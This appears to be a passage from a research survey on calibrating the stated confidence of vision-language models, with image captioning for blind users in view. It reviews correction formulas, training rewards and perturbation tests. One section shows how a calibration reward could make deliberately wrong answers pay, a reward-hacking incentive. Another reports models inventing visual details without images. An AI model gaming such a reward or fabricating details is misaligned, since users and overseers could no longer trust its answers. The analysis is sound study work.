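| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.558 | 0.547 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

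Across all eight models, the average gain for stated confidence on open-ended questions was 0.101. The average was 0.053 when it also included yes/no questions and a second measure of confidence, the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. The gain was smaller for this second measure, probably because the detector also relies on repeated answers and so added less new information.

The detector did little for yes/no questions because its score was only weakly related to whether those answers were right. The gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" worked better. Combined with agreement between samples, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC to 0.789, compared with 0.639 for the detector. However, it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and it left a larger calibration error than the detector for two of the three models tested.

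Hallucination-aware calibration also removed most of the original overconfidence, but ordinary Platt scaling did so without a detector. On open-ended questions, ECE was slightly higher with the detector than without it for all eight models. With equal-sized groups, the two methods had about the same ECE. Adding a detector improves ranking but requires 20 extra answers per question, which can be generated in parallel.

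The open-ended questions are the closest of these tests to captioning, but their answers averaged only about seven tokens. A captioner would need a detector score for each claim, and the fitted values may not carry over from answers such as "left lung" to descriptions of the label on a shampoo bottle.

### When the photos or the model change

A correction fitted on one kind of image can make stated confidence less accurate on another. Ferdous fitted temperature scaling on clean food photos, where Qwen2-VL-2B was slightly underconfident. The best temperature was 0.50, which doubles the log-odds and turns 90% into almost 99%. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on the clean photos and also fell on most of the degraded photos. On the darkest photos, where the model was usually wrong, the same correction raised a typical stated confidence of 87% to about 98%, and ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

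The model stated almost the same number for clear and dark photos, so no formula based on that number alone could correct it for both. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the photo reaches the model.

Some changes do less damage. When Byun and colleagues fitted hallucination-aware calibration on each of their three collections and tested it on the others, the choice of collection made fairly little difference. But all three consist of medical images, so this is little evidence of how well the calibration would carry over from benchmark photos to the ones blind users take.

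Corrections for text models also lose part of their benefit when the input changes. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the input in capital letters reduced one model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original text lowered the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116. The first correction therefore achieved 63% of the second's improvement. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the figure was about 38%.

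The same model can need a very different correction for a new task. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found a best T of 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. A T of 0.97 leaves a stated 95% almost unchanged, while 8.94 lowers it to 58%. A captioner that names objects, reads labels and judges colours may need a separate correction for each kind of claim.

In the medical study, 100 to 200 labelled questions were usually enough to fit a correction. For captions, the labelled examples should be claims from different photos. The harder part is getting photos like those users take and having a sighted person check the claims against them.

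The labelled claims also need to come from the model in use. In the medical study, the fitted values differed widely even within one model family. For example, with a detector score of 0, a stated 80% on an open-ended question becomes 58% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 27% for Qwen3-VL-8B. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that updates to proprietary models may change their answer quality and calibration. None of these studies measured a correction before and after such an update. A developer can do this by keeping the labelled photos, running the new version on them and having its new claims checked. The developer can then refit the formula before users hear the numbers.

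## Training models to state truer confidence

A correction formula can't distinguish a clear photo from a dark one if the model stated 95% confidence for both. Training changes the model itself, so it could in principle lead the model to state a different confidence for each photo. After an unreliable description, a trained model might assign "60" a higher probability than "95" as the next token.

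Each training example needs some signal of how confident the model should have been. The ideal signal is the probability that its answer is right, but nobody knows that probability for a single photo, so training methods differ mainly in what they use instead. Nearly all of them train on questions about images rather than free-form captions.

### Noise as a stand-in for doubt

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, deliberately spoil part of a photo and teach the model to state lower confidence the more they spoil it. They start from an existing collection of photos with questions and answers. One photo shows a steak on a plate:

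1. A small language model reads the question and answer and picks out the most important object, here "steak".
2. An object detector draws a box around the steak, and a second program traces its outline. This gives a mask that marks which pixels belong to the steak.
3. The software draws a target confidence between 0% and 100% and adds noise to the steak. The lower the target, the more noise it adds. The plate and background stay clear.
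4. The model sees the noisy photo with the original question and answer, and the software asks how certain it is that the answer is right. The target confidence is the correct reply.
5. Fine-tuning on many such examples makes the correct replies more probable.
6. A second round of training, called preference optimization, uses pairs of replies. It makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

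The question in step 4 presents the answer as another model's because Zhao and colleagues found that models often inflated their ratings when asked about themselves.

The software adds the noise in many small steps. For a target confidence c, in percent, the number of steps is:

steps = T_max × (1 − c ÷ 100)

T_max is the largest number of steps allowed. A target of 100% means no noise, and a target of 0% means all T_max steps. Each step shrinks every pixel value in the mask slightly and adds a little random noise:

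new value = √(1 − γ) × old value + √γ × random noise

The constant γ sets the strength of each step. The number of steps is proportional to the gap between the target confidence and 100%, but the loss of detail is not. After t steps, the pixel values have shrunk to (1 − γ)^(t ÷ 2) of their original size. For example, with the invented values T_max = 500 and γ = 0.01, a target of 80% leaves 61% of the original signal, a target of 50% leaves 28%, and a target of 20% leaves 13%.

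In the preference pairs, the worse reply always states a confidence of 100% minus the target. If the target is 80%, the model learns to prefer "80%" to "20%". This teaches it which half of the scale to use, but not whether 80% is better than 95%. At a target of 50%, the two replies are the same, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

### What the noise training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested four VLMs on POPE, the set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the photo. These are the results on the version with randomly chosen absent objects:

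| Model | ECE before | ECE after | "Accuracy" before | "Accuracy" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 | 0.423 | 25% | 67% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.412 | 0.405 | 11% | 71% |
| InternVL2 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 78% | 79% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.180 | 0.095 | 48% | 69% |

Phi-3.5's calibration error fell by almost half, while Qwen2-VL's hardly changed. The "accuracy" columns show much larger gains, but they measure how often the model gives the right answer the highest confidence when it rates each candidate, not how often it answers correctly. Qwen2-VL started at 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between yes and no, perhaps because it often gave both answers the same confidence and ties counted as failures. Its ordinary accuracy on MME, a general test of VLMs, was 86% before training and 88% after.

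Qwen2-VL became much better at rating the right answer above the wrong one, but its stated confidence was still off by about 40 points on average. Some of the other gains are also smaller than they seem. Qwen-VL's Brier score on AMBER's attribute questions improved from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always stating 50%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2-VL with parts of the method removed or changed, and tested them on POPE's adversarial questions. Fine-tuning alone brought moderate gains, and preference optimization alone brought almost none. Adding noise to the whole image did not improve calibration, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the noise has to fall on the object in question. That is plausible, since a model trained with noise everywhere can match the target confidence by judging the photo's overall quality, regardless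 of the question. But POPE's photos are mostly clear, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of noise would help more with a blind user's photo, which may be dark or blurred all over.

A more basic objection is that the targets are based on noise levels, not on how often the model is right at each level. A target of 50% means half the maximum number of noise steps, and the researchers chose that maximum. If they had doubled it, 50% would have meant twice as many steps. A steak on a dinner plate may be easy to guess under heavy noise, while light noise can make the small print on a bottle unreadable. An untouched photo always gets a target of 100%, even if it shows a bottle that people would struggle to identify. The method also can't directly teach low confidence in a hallucinated object, such as a fork, because an object that isn't in the photo has no outline to fill with noise.

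### Rewarding honest numbers

Reinforcement learning needs no target confidence. The model answers a question and states a confidence, the software checks the answer, and the model gets a reward that depends on both. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind for text models, called RLCR. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, describe it as:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

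Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. A right answer stated with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer stated with the same confidence scores −0.81. A wrong answer stated with 20% confidence scores −0.04.

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, often eight, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. The stated confidence is part of the generated text, so training changes it along with the answer.

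If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states c, the expected reward is:

q − [(c − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (c − q)²

The model does best by stating c = q, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The remaining term, q², grows with q, so an answer that is more likely to be correct also gets a higher reward. The reward includes "correct" as a separate term because, with the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by calling every photo a bicycle and stating 0% confidence.

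### Separate confidence for seeing and for reasoning

A single number can't tell a user what kind of error to expect. A model may misread a label, or it may read the label correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Xiao and colleagues therefore train the model to describe what it sees, reason about it, give an answer, and then state two scores from 0 to 10, one for the seeing and one for the reasoning. Software converts these to v and r, between 0 and 1, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

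combined confidence = 2 × v × r ÷ (v + r)

If v is 0.3 and r is 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.54 ÷ 1.2 = 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.6. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which makes sense because good reasoning can't make up for a misread label. In a comparison on Qwen3-VL-4B, the harmonic mean gave an ECE of 0.098, against 0.145 for the ordinary average and 0.121 for taking the lower score.

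The harmonic mean can overstate the chance that both steps are right. If two independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 81%, but the harmonic mean is 90%. Training can make up for this because the reward depends on how well the harmonic mean matches the outcome, so the model can learn to state lower confidence for each step.

An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not whether the model's description of the image was. Xiao and colleagues estimate that from the model's own probabilities:

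1. The model writes its description, and the software records the probabilities it gave to every possible token at each position.
2. The software covers a random 80% of the image and computes the probabilities again for the same text.
3. It measures how much the probabilities changed (the KL divergence). A large change means the words depended on the image.
4. It measures how spread out the original probabilities were (the entropy). A low value means the model had a clear favorite at most positions.
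5. It combines the two measures:

visual certainty = log(change) − log(spread)

If "fork" came from the language prior, covering the photo would hardly change its probability, so the word would score low. Han and colleagues use a similar comparison, between a photo and a blank input, to score claims. With invented figures, a description with a change of 0.8 and a spread of 0.4 scores 0.69, while one with the same spread but a change of 0.1 scores −1.39.

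To check this signal, Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B write 1,500 detailed captions and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge which were correct. Visual certainty separated correct from incorrect captions with an AUROC of 0.746. This experiment is the part of their work closest to captioning, but it tests an internal measure of whole captions, not the confidence stated to a user.

The software then rescales each score against the others in the same training batch. An average description gets a target of 0.5, and one a standard deviation above average gets 0.73. Because the targets are relative, the average would still be about 0.5 in a batch of easy images where every description might be right. The seeing score is therefore better for comparing how doubtful descriptions are than for estimating the chance that one is right, and only the combined number has to match real outcomes.

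The full reward is:

reward = correct − 2 × (combined − correct)² − 0.4 × (v − visual target)²

The method also increases the penalty on doubtful words in the description by up to 10% when an attempt does worse than its group's average.

Because the squared error has a weight of 2, the reward can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. Leaving the visual term aside, an honest attempt with a chance q of being right has an expected reward of at most q − 2q(1 − q), which is negative when q is below 50%. For a question the model would get right 40% of the time, that is −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. With a weight of 1, as in RLCR, an honest attempt never does worse than a deliberately wrong answer. Nothing in the results suggests that the models learned to answer wrongly on purpose, since their accuracy rose, but a developer who tracked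 only calibration wouldn't notice if they did.

### Results, and a less favorable re-test

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them with diagrams, geometry or exam questions. The averages were:

| Model | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
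| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

Much of the drop in ECE relative to the untrained models comes from more accurate answers. The untrained 4B model's average confidence was about 94%, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE. If it had kept that confidence and reached 72.7% accuracy, its ECE would have been about 0.21. The comparison with RLCR is fairer because accuracy was similar. Stating two scores instead of one did not help by itself (ECE 0.164). ECE improved when the reward also included the visual target.

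A-OKVQA asks common-sense questions about everyday photos, which are closer to what a captioner describes. Training barely changed calibration on these questions. The 4B model's ECE went from 0.022 to 0.017 and the 8B model's from 0.057 to 0.059. Both started low, so there was little overconfidence to remove. Ranking did improve, with AUROC rising from 0.584 to 0.695 for the 4B model and from 0.642 to 0.691 for the 8B model.

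The trained 4B model also lowered its confidence more when the image was missing. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 83% to 22%. The untrained model's fell only from 93% to 70%, even though the questions were about the images.

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) got weaker results on medical images in *Separating Capability from Confidence*. They retrained two small VLMs, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, on about 4,900 questions. After RLCR training, both models stated only 0% or 100% confidence. Training with a reward for correctness alone was worse. After it, in the run that Xie and colleagues examined, MedGemma stated 100% confidence on all 1,061 test questions.

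In theory, the Brier reward should lead a model to state 70% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. But in any single attempt, an extreme confidence gets the highest reward. A right answer scores 1 at a stated 100% and 0.91 at 70%, while a wrong answer scores 0 at a stated 0% and −0.49 at 70%. Stating 70% is best only on average over many similar attempts. Short training on a narrow set of questions may include too few of them, though Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

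In the re-test, VL-Calibration did better than RLCR but far worse than in the original study. On six medical test sets that the models had not trained on, its ECE averaged 0.306 for Qwen and 0.264 for MedGemma, compared with 0.438 and 0.371 for the untrained models. It also reduced accuracy. On the familiar test set, MedGemma was right 59% of the time, compared with 68% after training for correct answers alone.

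This is not a clean replication, because most of the models were smaller, the training was much shorter, and Xie and colleagues were proposing a rival method. Their method leaves the answering model unchanged and trains small networks to compute a confidence from that model's internal activity. For Qwen, this gave an ECE of 0.031 on the familiar test set but 0.217 on the six others. With either method, good calibration on images like those used in training is weak evidence of good calibration on other kinds of images.

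### Measuring how often the model is right

Asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers is a third option, between using a noise level and using a single right-or-wrong outcome. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Just how sure are you?* with multiple-choice questions about medical images. They prepare four versions of each training question by combining either the original image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. To alter the options, they shuffle them and replace the wrong ones with options from similar questions.

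The model answers each version ten times. If it is right nine times with the image and three times with the black one (invented figures), the confidence targets are 90% and 30%. Unlike the noise levels of Zhao and colleagues, these targets estimate how often this model is right. The black images also train the model for problems that blind users encounter, such as taking a photo with a thumb over the lens.

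Fine-tuning then balances four aims:

- The stated confidence should match the share of right answers, measured with a squared error as in the Brier score.
- It should stay near 50% unless there is good reason to move. Senoglu and colleagues added this because confidence otherwise collapsed towards the extremes.
- When accuracy drops between two versions of a question, confidence should drop by the same amount.
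- The reasoning and answer should stay close to what the original model would have written.

The second aim can make a model underconfident. For MedGemma-4B, the first aim had a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8. If these were the only two, the best stated confidence for an answer that is right 90% of the time would be:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The third aim counteracts some of this by spreading the numbers out again. The results for MedGemma, trained on questions from OmniMedVQA, were:

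| Test set | Right after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, ECE rose although the model had become more accurate, possibly because of the pull towards 50%. SteerConf, a method that combines replies to several prompts, had a much lower ECE of 0.050 there, but its AUROC was only 0.693. The trained model is the better starting point because a developer can correct its confidence numbers afterwards with a formula such as Platt scaling, but that formula can't improve SteerConf's ranking of correct answers above wrong ones.

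MedXpertQA shows the opposite problem. Its questions were too hard for the model, and training brought the model's stated confidence much closer to its low accuracy. But with an AUROC of 0.514, that confidence gave almost no help in finding the few right answers. A user would usefully learn to distrust the model on such questions, but would have little way to tell which answers were right.

Removing the third aim lowered AUROC on OmniMedVQA by about a fifth, while ECE improved slightly. Removing the fourth lowered MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA by 15 points. When the fourth aim was removed for a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, about 22% of its replies gave the confidence in the wrong format, such as a ratio or a phrase. The full method needed only 4,000 training questions and changed less than 0.1% of each model's parameters. But all the questions were multiple-choice, and Senoglu and colleagues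 expect open-ended answers to be much harder to calibrate.

### Looking again when confidence is low

A trained confidence can also control what the system does next. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, use it to decide when a VLM should take a second look:

1. The model answers and states a confidence. If this is at least 50%, the user gets the answer.
2. If it is lower, the software crops and enlarges the part of the image that the model attended to most while answering, and asks again.
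3. If the second confidence is at least 50%, the user gets the new answer. Otherwise the system replies "I am not sure."

The model first learns the output format from 50,000 examples. It then trains with reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts, making eight attempts at each. The reward combines correctness with a Brier term and a bonus for reducing the calibration error within the group of attempts. It also favors "I am not sure" when fewer than 40% of the attempts are right, and penalizes that response when the model could have answered. A small deduction for length discourages padding.

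On POPE's adversarial questions, InternVL3-8B had an ECE of 0.175 before training. Reinforcement learning without the calibration terms raised it to 0.272, even though the model answered more questions correctly. Training with the full SAVOR reward lowered ECE to 0.085 and raised AUROC from 0.645 to 0.864. When Ding and colleagues removed only the calibration terms from the reward, ECE was 0.268 and accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that those terms caused the improvement.

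The second look did not affect calibration, but it improved answers. Without it, the F1 score on POPE, which combines precision and recall, fell from 92.4 to 90.5. The system took a second look on 14% of prompts, which made it about 17% slower overall. Enlarging a small label may reveal print that the model missed, but it can't sharpen a blurred photo. Ding and colleagues also report that some errors remain when strong language priors contradict the image.

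A 50% threshold is also far below the 95% that the man with the bottle needs before he acts on a caption. If SAVOR were 60% confident, it would give him an answer without looking again. A developer could raise the threshold, but SAVOR would then take more second looks and reply "I am not sure" more often.

### A confidence tag on every sentence

For a caption, users need to know which part is doubtful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, train text-only models to add a tag from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A false sentence does not cost the model anything in the confidence reward if its tag is low enough. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference texts and gives it a factuality score f, also converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, the reward for a sentence with confidence c is:

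f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

The logarithmic penalty punishes confident errors more sharply than the Brier score does. If a false sentence's stated confidence rises from 90% to 99%, the squared error grows from 0.81 to 0.98, but the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Zhang and colleagues also reward informative answers, because otherwise a model could score well by writing only safe sentences, such as the remarks about a calm atmosphere that captioners add at the end.

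They tested Llama-3-8B on descriptions of people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about. The rank correlation shows how well the tags put the sentences in order of factuality:

| Method | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked for tags | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Comparison of several sampled answers | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.59 |
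| Reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.63 |

The untrained model had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but its tags barely distinguished true sentences from false ones. The trained model also did well on biographies, a test set it had not trained on, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with 0.209 for the untrained model. It wrote the answer and the tags in one pass, which was about 20 times faster than comparing sampled answers.

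Zhang and colleagues also looked at which tags the models gave the highest probability, and found a likely reason why fine-tuning alone did worse. After one true sentence, all versions ranked "10" first, but the model trained with reinforcement learning ranked 9, 8 and 7 next, while the fine-tuned model ranked 0 and 1 next. Ordinary fine-tuning treats each number as a separate token, so when the target is 10, it penalizes "9" as much as "0". Zhao and colleagues' first training stage has the same weakness.

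No one appears to have published a test of whether such trained tags are calibrated in free image captions. SAVOR comes closest. It trains a model to attach a confidence to each phrase about an object, attribute, count or spatial relation, using a reward that compares these numbers with object labels, text found in the image and simple automatic checks. This phrase-level training seems to improve descriptions, since SAVOR's F1 score on the description part of AMBER fell from 80.5 to 77.4 without it. But Ding and colleagues report calibration only for the confidence in whole answers, so it is unknown whether phrases marked 80% are right about 80% of the time.

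A captioning version of LoVeC would face two difficulties. One sentence can contain several claims, and a single confidence tag would not show which of them is doubtful. Captions would also be harder to fact-check during training. Zhang and colleagues could use a copy of the model itself to score sentences during reinforcement learning because the copy had reference texts to check them against. A photo taken under someone's sink comes with no such text. A copy of the captioner that looks at the same photo may misread the label in the same way, and training would then reward high confidence in the mistake.

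## Tests of whether confidence depends on the image

A captioner can have a low calibration error without basing its confidence on the photo. In an invented example, it makes 100 claims about colors, 90 of them true, and 100 about labels, 60 of them true. It states 90% confidence in every color claim and 60% in every label claim. Its ECE is 0, and its AUROC is 0.70 because color claims are true more often than label claims. But its confidence depends only on the kind of claim, so the man with the bathroom cleaner would hear 60% whether the label in his photo was sharp or unreadable.

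Researchers can test what a captioner's confidence depends on by changing one thing, such as the image or the model's written reasoning, while keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the confidence changes as it should. It should stay the same if the captioner is right just as often on slightly blurred photos, but fall by about 50 points if accuracy falls from 90% to 40%.

### Damaged photos

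In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus questions about the same photos with random noise, blur or JPEG compression added at five levels of severity. They asked 36 easy questions, such as what color a plane was, about everyday photos. Another 29 hard questions and 13 counting questions came from the Japanese photo set that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro had built.

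On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. On the hard questions, accuracy fell more, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened under all three kinds of damage. When asked what was on a sheep in a clean photo, GPT-4V correctly answered, with 95% confidence, that there was a tag on its ear. After fairly mild noise was added to the photo, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual.

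Confidence did sometimes fall when the image was damaged. Claude became less confident about the location of a bridge in Kyoto as the blur increased, but its confidence was still at least 60% when it wrongly placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy. The counting prompt asked for a range with a 95% chance of containing the true number. The models' ranges contained it less than 25% of the time in most conditions, even when the images were undamaged.

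The models could also decline to answer, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left those cases out of both accuracy and confidence. GPT-4V declined far more of the hard questions than of the easy ones and had the lowest ECE on the hard questions. Its lower ECE may come partly from skipping the worst images. Declining is useful to a blind user, because "I can't tell what this is" is a reason to take another photo. The models recognized heavy blur more often than noise and sometimes mistook a noisy photo for a pointillist painting.

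The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, but these came from only 78 questions, so a few unusual photos could have a large effect on the results. The three models are also old. Ferdous later found the same steady confidence in a small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, using a multiple-choice test that did not let the model decline to answer.

### Training with clean and noisy pairs

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, measured internal confidence, not the number a model states. At each step they take the k most probable tokens and compute:

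token confidence = −(1 ÷ k) × Σ log(probability)

They then average this over the whole response. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97, so a higher value means that the model strongly favored one token. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round, but its training reward treats higher values as more confident.)

When Du and colleagues added more and more noise to the key part of an image, accuracy fell sharply but average confidence hardly changed. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger model, Gemini 2.5. Corrupted inputs cut its accuracy from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its internal confidence only fell from 99.7% to 98.5%. Step-by-step reasoning made this worse, pushing confidence to nearly 100% at every level of corruption in six of the eight models tested.

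Du and colleagues propose a remedy based on reinforcement learning. They take 1,936 problems and make a noisy copy of each image, with the noise on the parts that matter most. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers with both versions. Besides rewards for a correct answer and the right format, it gets:

α × tanh(β × (confidence with original − confidence with noisy copy)) + confidence × (1 if right, −1 if wrong)

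The constants α and β set the size and steepness of the first part, which rewards a drop in confidence when the image is noisy. The second part rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems with pictures, the results were:

| Image | Change in confidence, before training | Change in confidence, after training | ECE before | ECE after |
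|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.646 | 0.622 |
| Noise added | −0.32 | −1.39 | 0.662 | 0.638 |
| Part covered | −0.24 | −1.13 | 0.662 | 0.651 |
| Viewpoint changed | +0.09 | −1.29 | 0.650 | 0.642 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 0.654 | 0.631 |

The changes are on the log-probability scale, not in percentage points. Training made confidence several times more responsive to image damage, but the model remained badly overconfident. On the original images, ECE fell by 2.3 points while accuracy rose by 3.4 points, so the accuracy gain alone could explain the drop in ECE.

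The second part of the reward may explain why. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model's confidence is c, the expected value of that part is:

q × c − (1 − q) × c = (2q − 1) × c

At q = 0.7 this is 0.4 × c, which is highest at full confidence, so unlike the Brier score, the reward pushes confidence to an extreme. The first part has a different weakness, which is that it rewards a drop even when the model can still answer correctly from the noisy copy. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies clean and corrupted pairs to the confidence a model writes, again with multiple-choice problems.

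### Blurring one region, or removing the whole image

Even if adding noise to a whole image changes a model's confidence, that doesn't show whether the model uses the part that matters. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred only the region a question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. In six open VLMs, they barely changed for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. In a check with one model, blurring the entire image left them nearly unchanged for only 6% of questions.

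The vision encoder's output usually reflected the blur. On a set of these unaffected questions, simple classifiers using that output could tell blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. On the yes/no questions of POPE, stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with sensitivity to the blur, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.05 in all six models.

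An answer that doesn't depend on the blurred region can still be right, since the model may be able to infer it from the rest of the scene. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of answers were wrong, compared with none of the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark, the least sensitive fifth had fewer errors than the most sensitive fifth (15% versus 25%). Insensitivity is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong.

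In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories but attached no images. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included license plates and expiration dates. If a blind user's photo of food failed to upload, a captioner could make up an expiration date.

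That test counted answers without hedges rather than measuring numerical confidence. Asadi and colleagues also found that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without the images. This complicates all tests that use benchmark questions, because high confidence without the image may be justified if the wording of a question is enough to answer it.

### Swapping, hiding and doubting the reasoning

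*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image the same and changes the text that a model writes before it states its confidence. This text, which the paper calls the trajectory, consists of a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. The paper compares Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration-4B, the version that Xiao and colleagues trained to score its perception and its reasoning separately.

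First, they swapped one part of the trajectory at a time. Another VLM wrote five alternative descriptions and five alternative lines of reasoning for each problem. For answers, they substituted other candidate answers. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence from 0 to 10, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They counted a value of 0.1 or less as little change. The share of comparisons with little change, across four mathematical benchmarks, was:

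| Part swapped | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Calibration training appears to have made confidence less dependent on the text. The effect on descriptions was much smaller in the 8-billion-parameter models (64–73% before, 70–79% after). Yang and colleagues report that other training methods slightly reduced the problem.

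The description results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the other VLM was instructed to keep each alternative true to the image and preserve the answer, and a model should be equally confident however it words a correct description. The answer results are more worrying, because changing the answer while keeping the same reasoning should usually change the confidence, though the same low confidence can be appropriate for two wrong answers. The 0.1 threshold also allows large shifts in confidence. If a model's chance of writing "9" falls from 80% to 45% and its chance of writing "1" rises from 20% to 55%, the divergence is just under 0.1, but its average confidence falls from 7.4 to 4.6.

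Next, Yang and colleagues let each model write its reasoning as usual, then blocked 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the reasoning tokens from the computation that produces the confidence. The image and answer stayed available. Confidence fell modestly as up to 75% of the reasoning was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden, sometimes above its original level. The researchers had expected a steady fall, and conclude that the models make little use of their reasoning when they state confidence.

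The rise could also have occurred because reasoning with three-quarters of its words missing is garbled, which could lower confidence by itself, whereas hiding all of the reasoning leaves an ordinary question and answer. Hiding the text may also come too late to remove its influence. The text-only model that Kumaran and colleagues studied formed its confidence just after the answer. If VLMs do the same, and the block affects only the confidence tokens, a summary of the reasoning may remain in the answer.

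The third test used the models' own expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". These appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's trajectories and 57.2% of VL-Calibration-4B's. For each one, Yang and colleagues cut off the reasoning at two points, just before the phrase and after the sentence that followed it. They attached the model's original answer to both versions and measured the model's confidence.

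In one case, Qwen3-VL-4B interrupted itself six times, reached a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10. The twelve confidence readings, one before and one after each interruption, stayed within a narrow band, and neither set was consistently higher. If the doubts had lowered confidence, the readings after the interruptions should have been lower. A user who heard only the answer and the 9 wouldn't know that the model had interrupted itself. A single error at 9 out of 10 doesn't show poor calibration, so the readings are better evidence than the final number.

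Across all these phrases, Qwen's confidence changed by at most 2 points in 78.5% of cases and VL-Calibration's in 49.0%. Neither model's confidence fell systematically. Some of this is reasonable, because the list of phrases included "actually", which may not signal doubt, and a recheck that confirms an earlier step is a reason for more confidence. Still, a developer can't assume that a model's visible self-correction will affect its stated confidence.

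### The two trajectory-grounding scores

Yang and colleagues turned two of these tests into scores. They first calculate an average confidence from the model's probabilities, so that a 60% chance of writing "9" and a 40% chance of writing "7" count as 0.82. The first trajectory-grounding score, TGS-self, compares this confidence with and without the model's own reasoning:

TGS-self = average of (confidence with reasoning visible − confidence with reasoning hidden)

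The second, TGS-pair, uses prepared texts with and without a planted error:

TGS-pair = average of (confidence with correct version − confidence with flawed version)

A flawed description contains one false observation, such as a wrong count or color. A flawed line of reasoning contains one mistake but keeps the final answer, and a flawed answer is a wrong one. The test covers 18,295 problems from ten benchmarks and averages the results for the three kinds of error.

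| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
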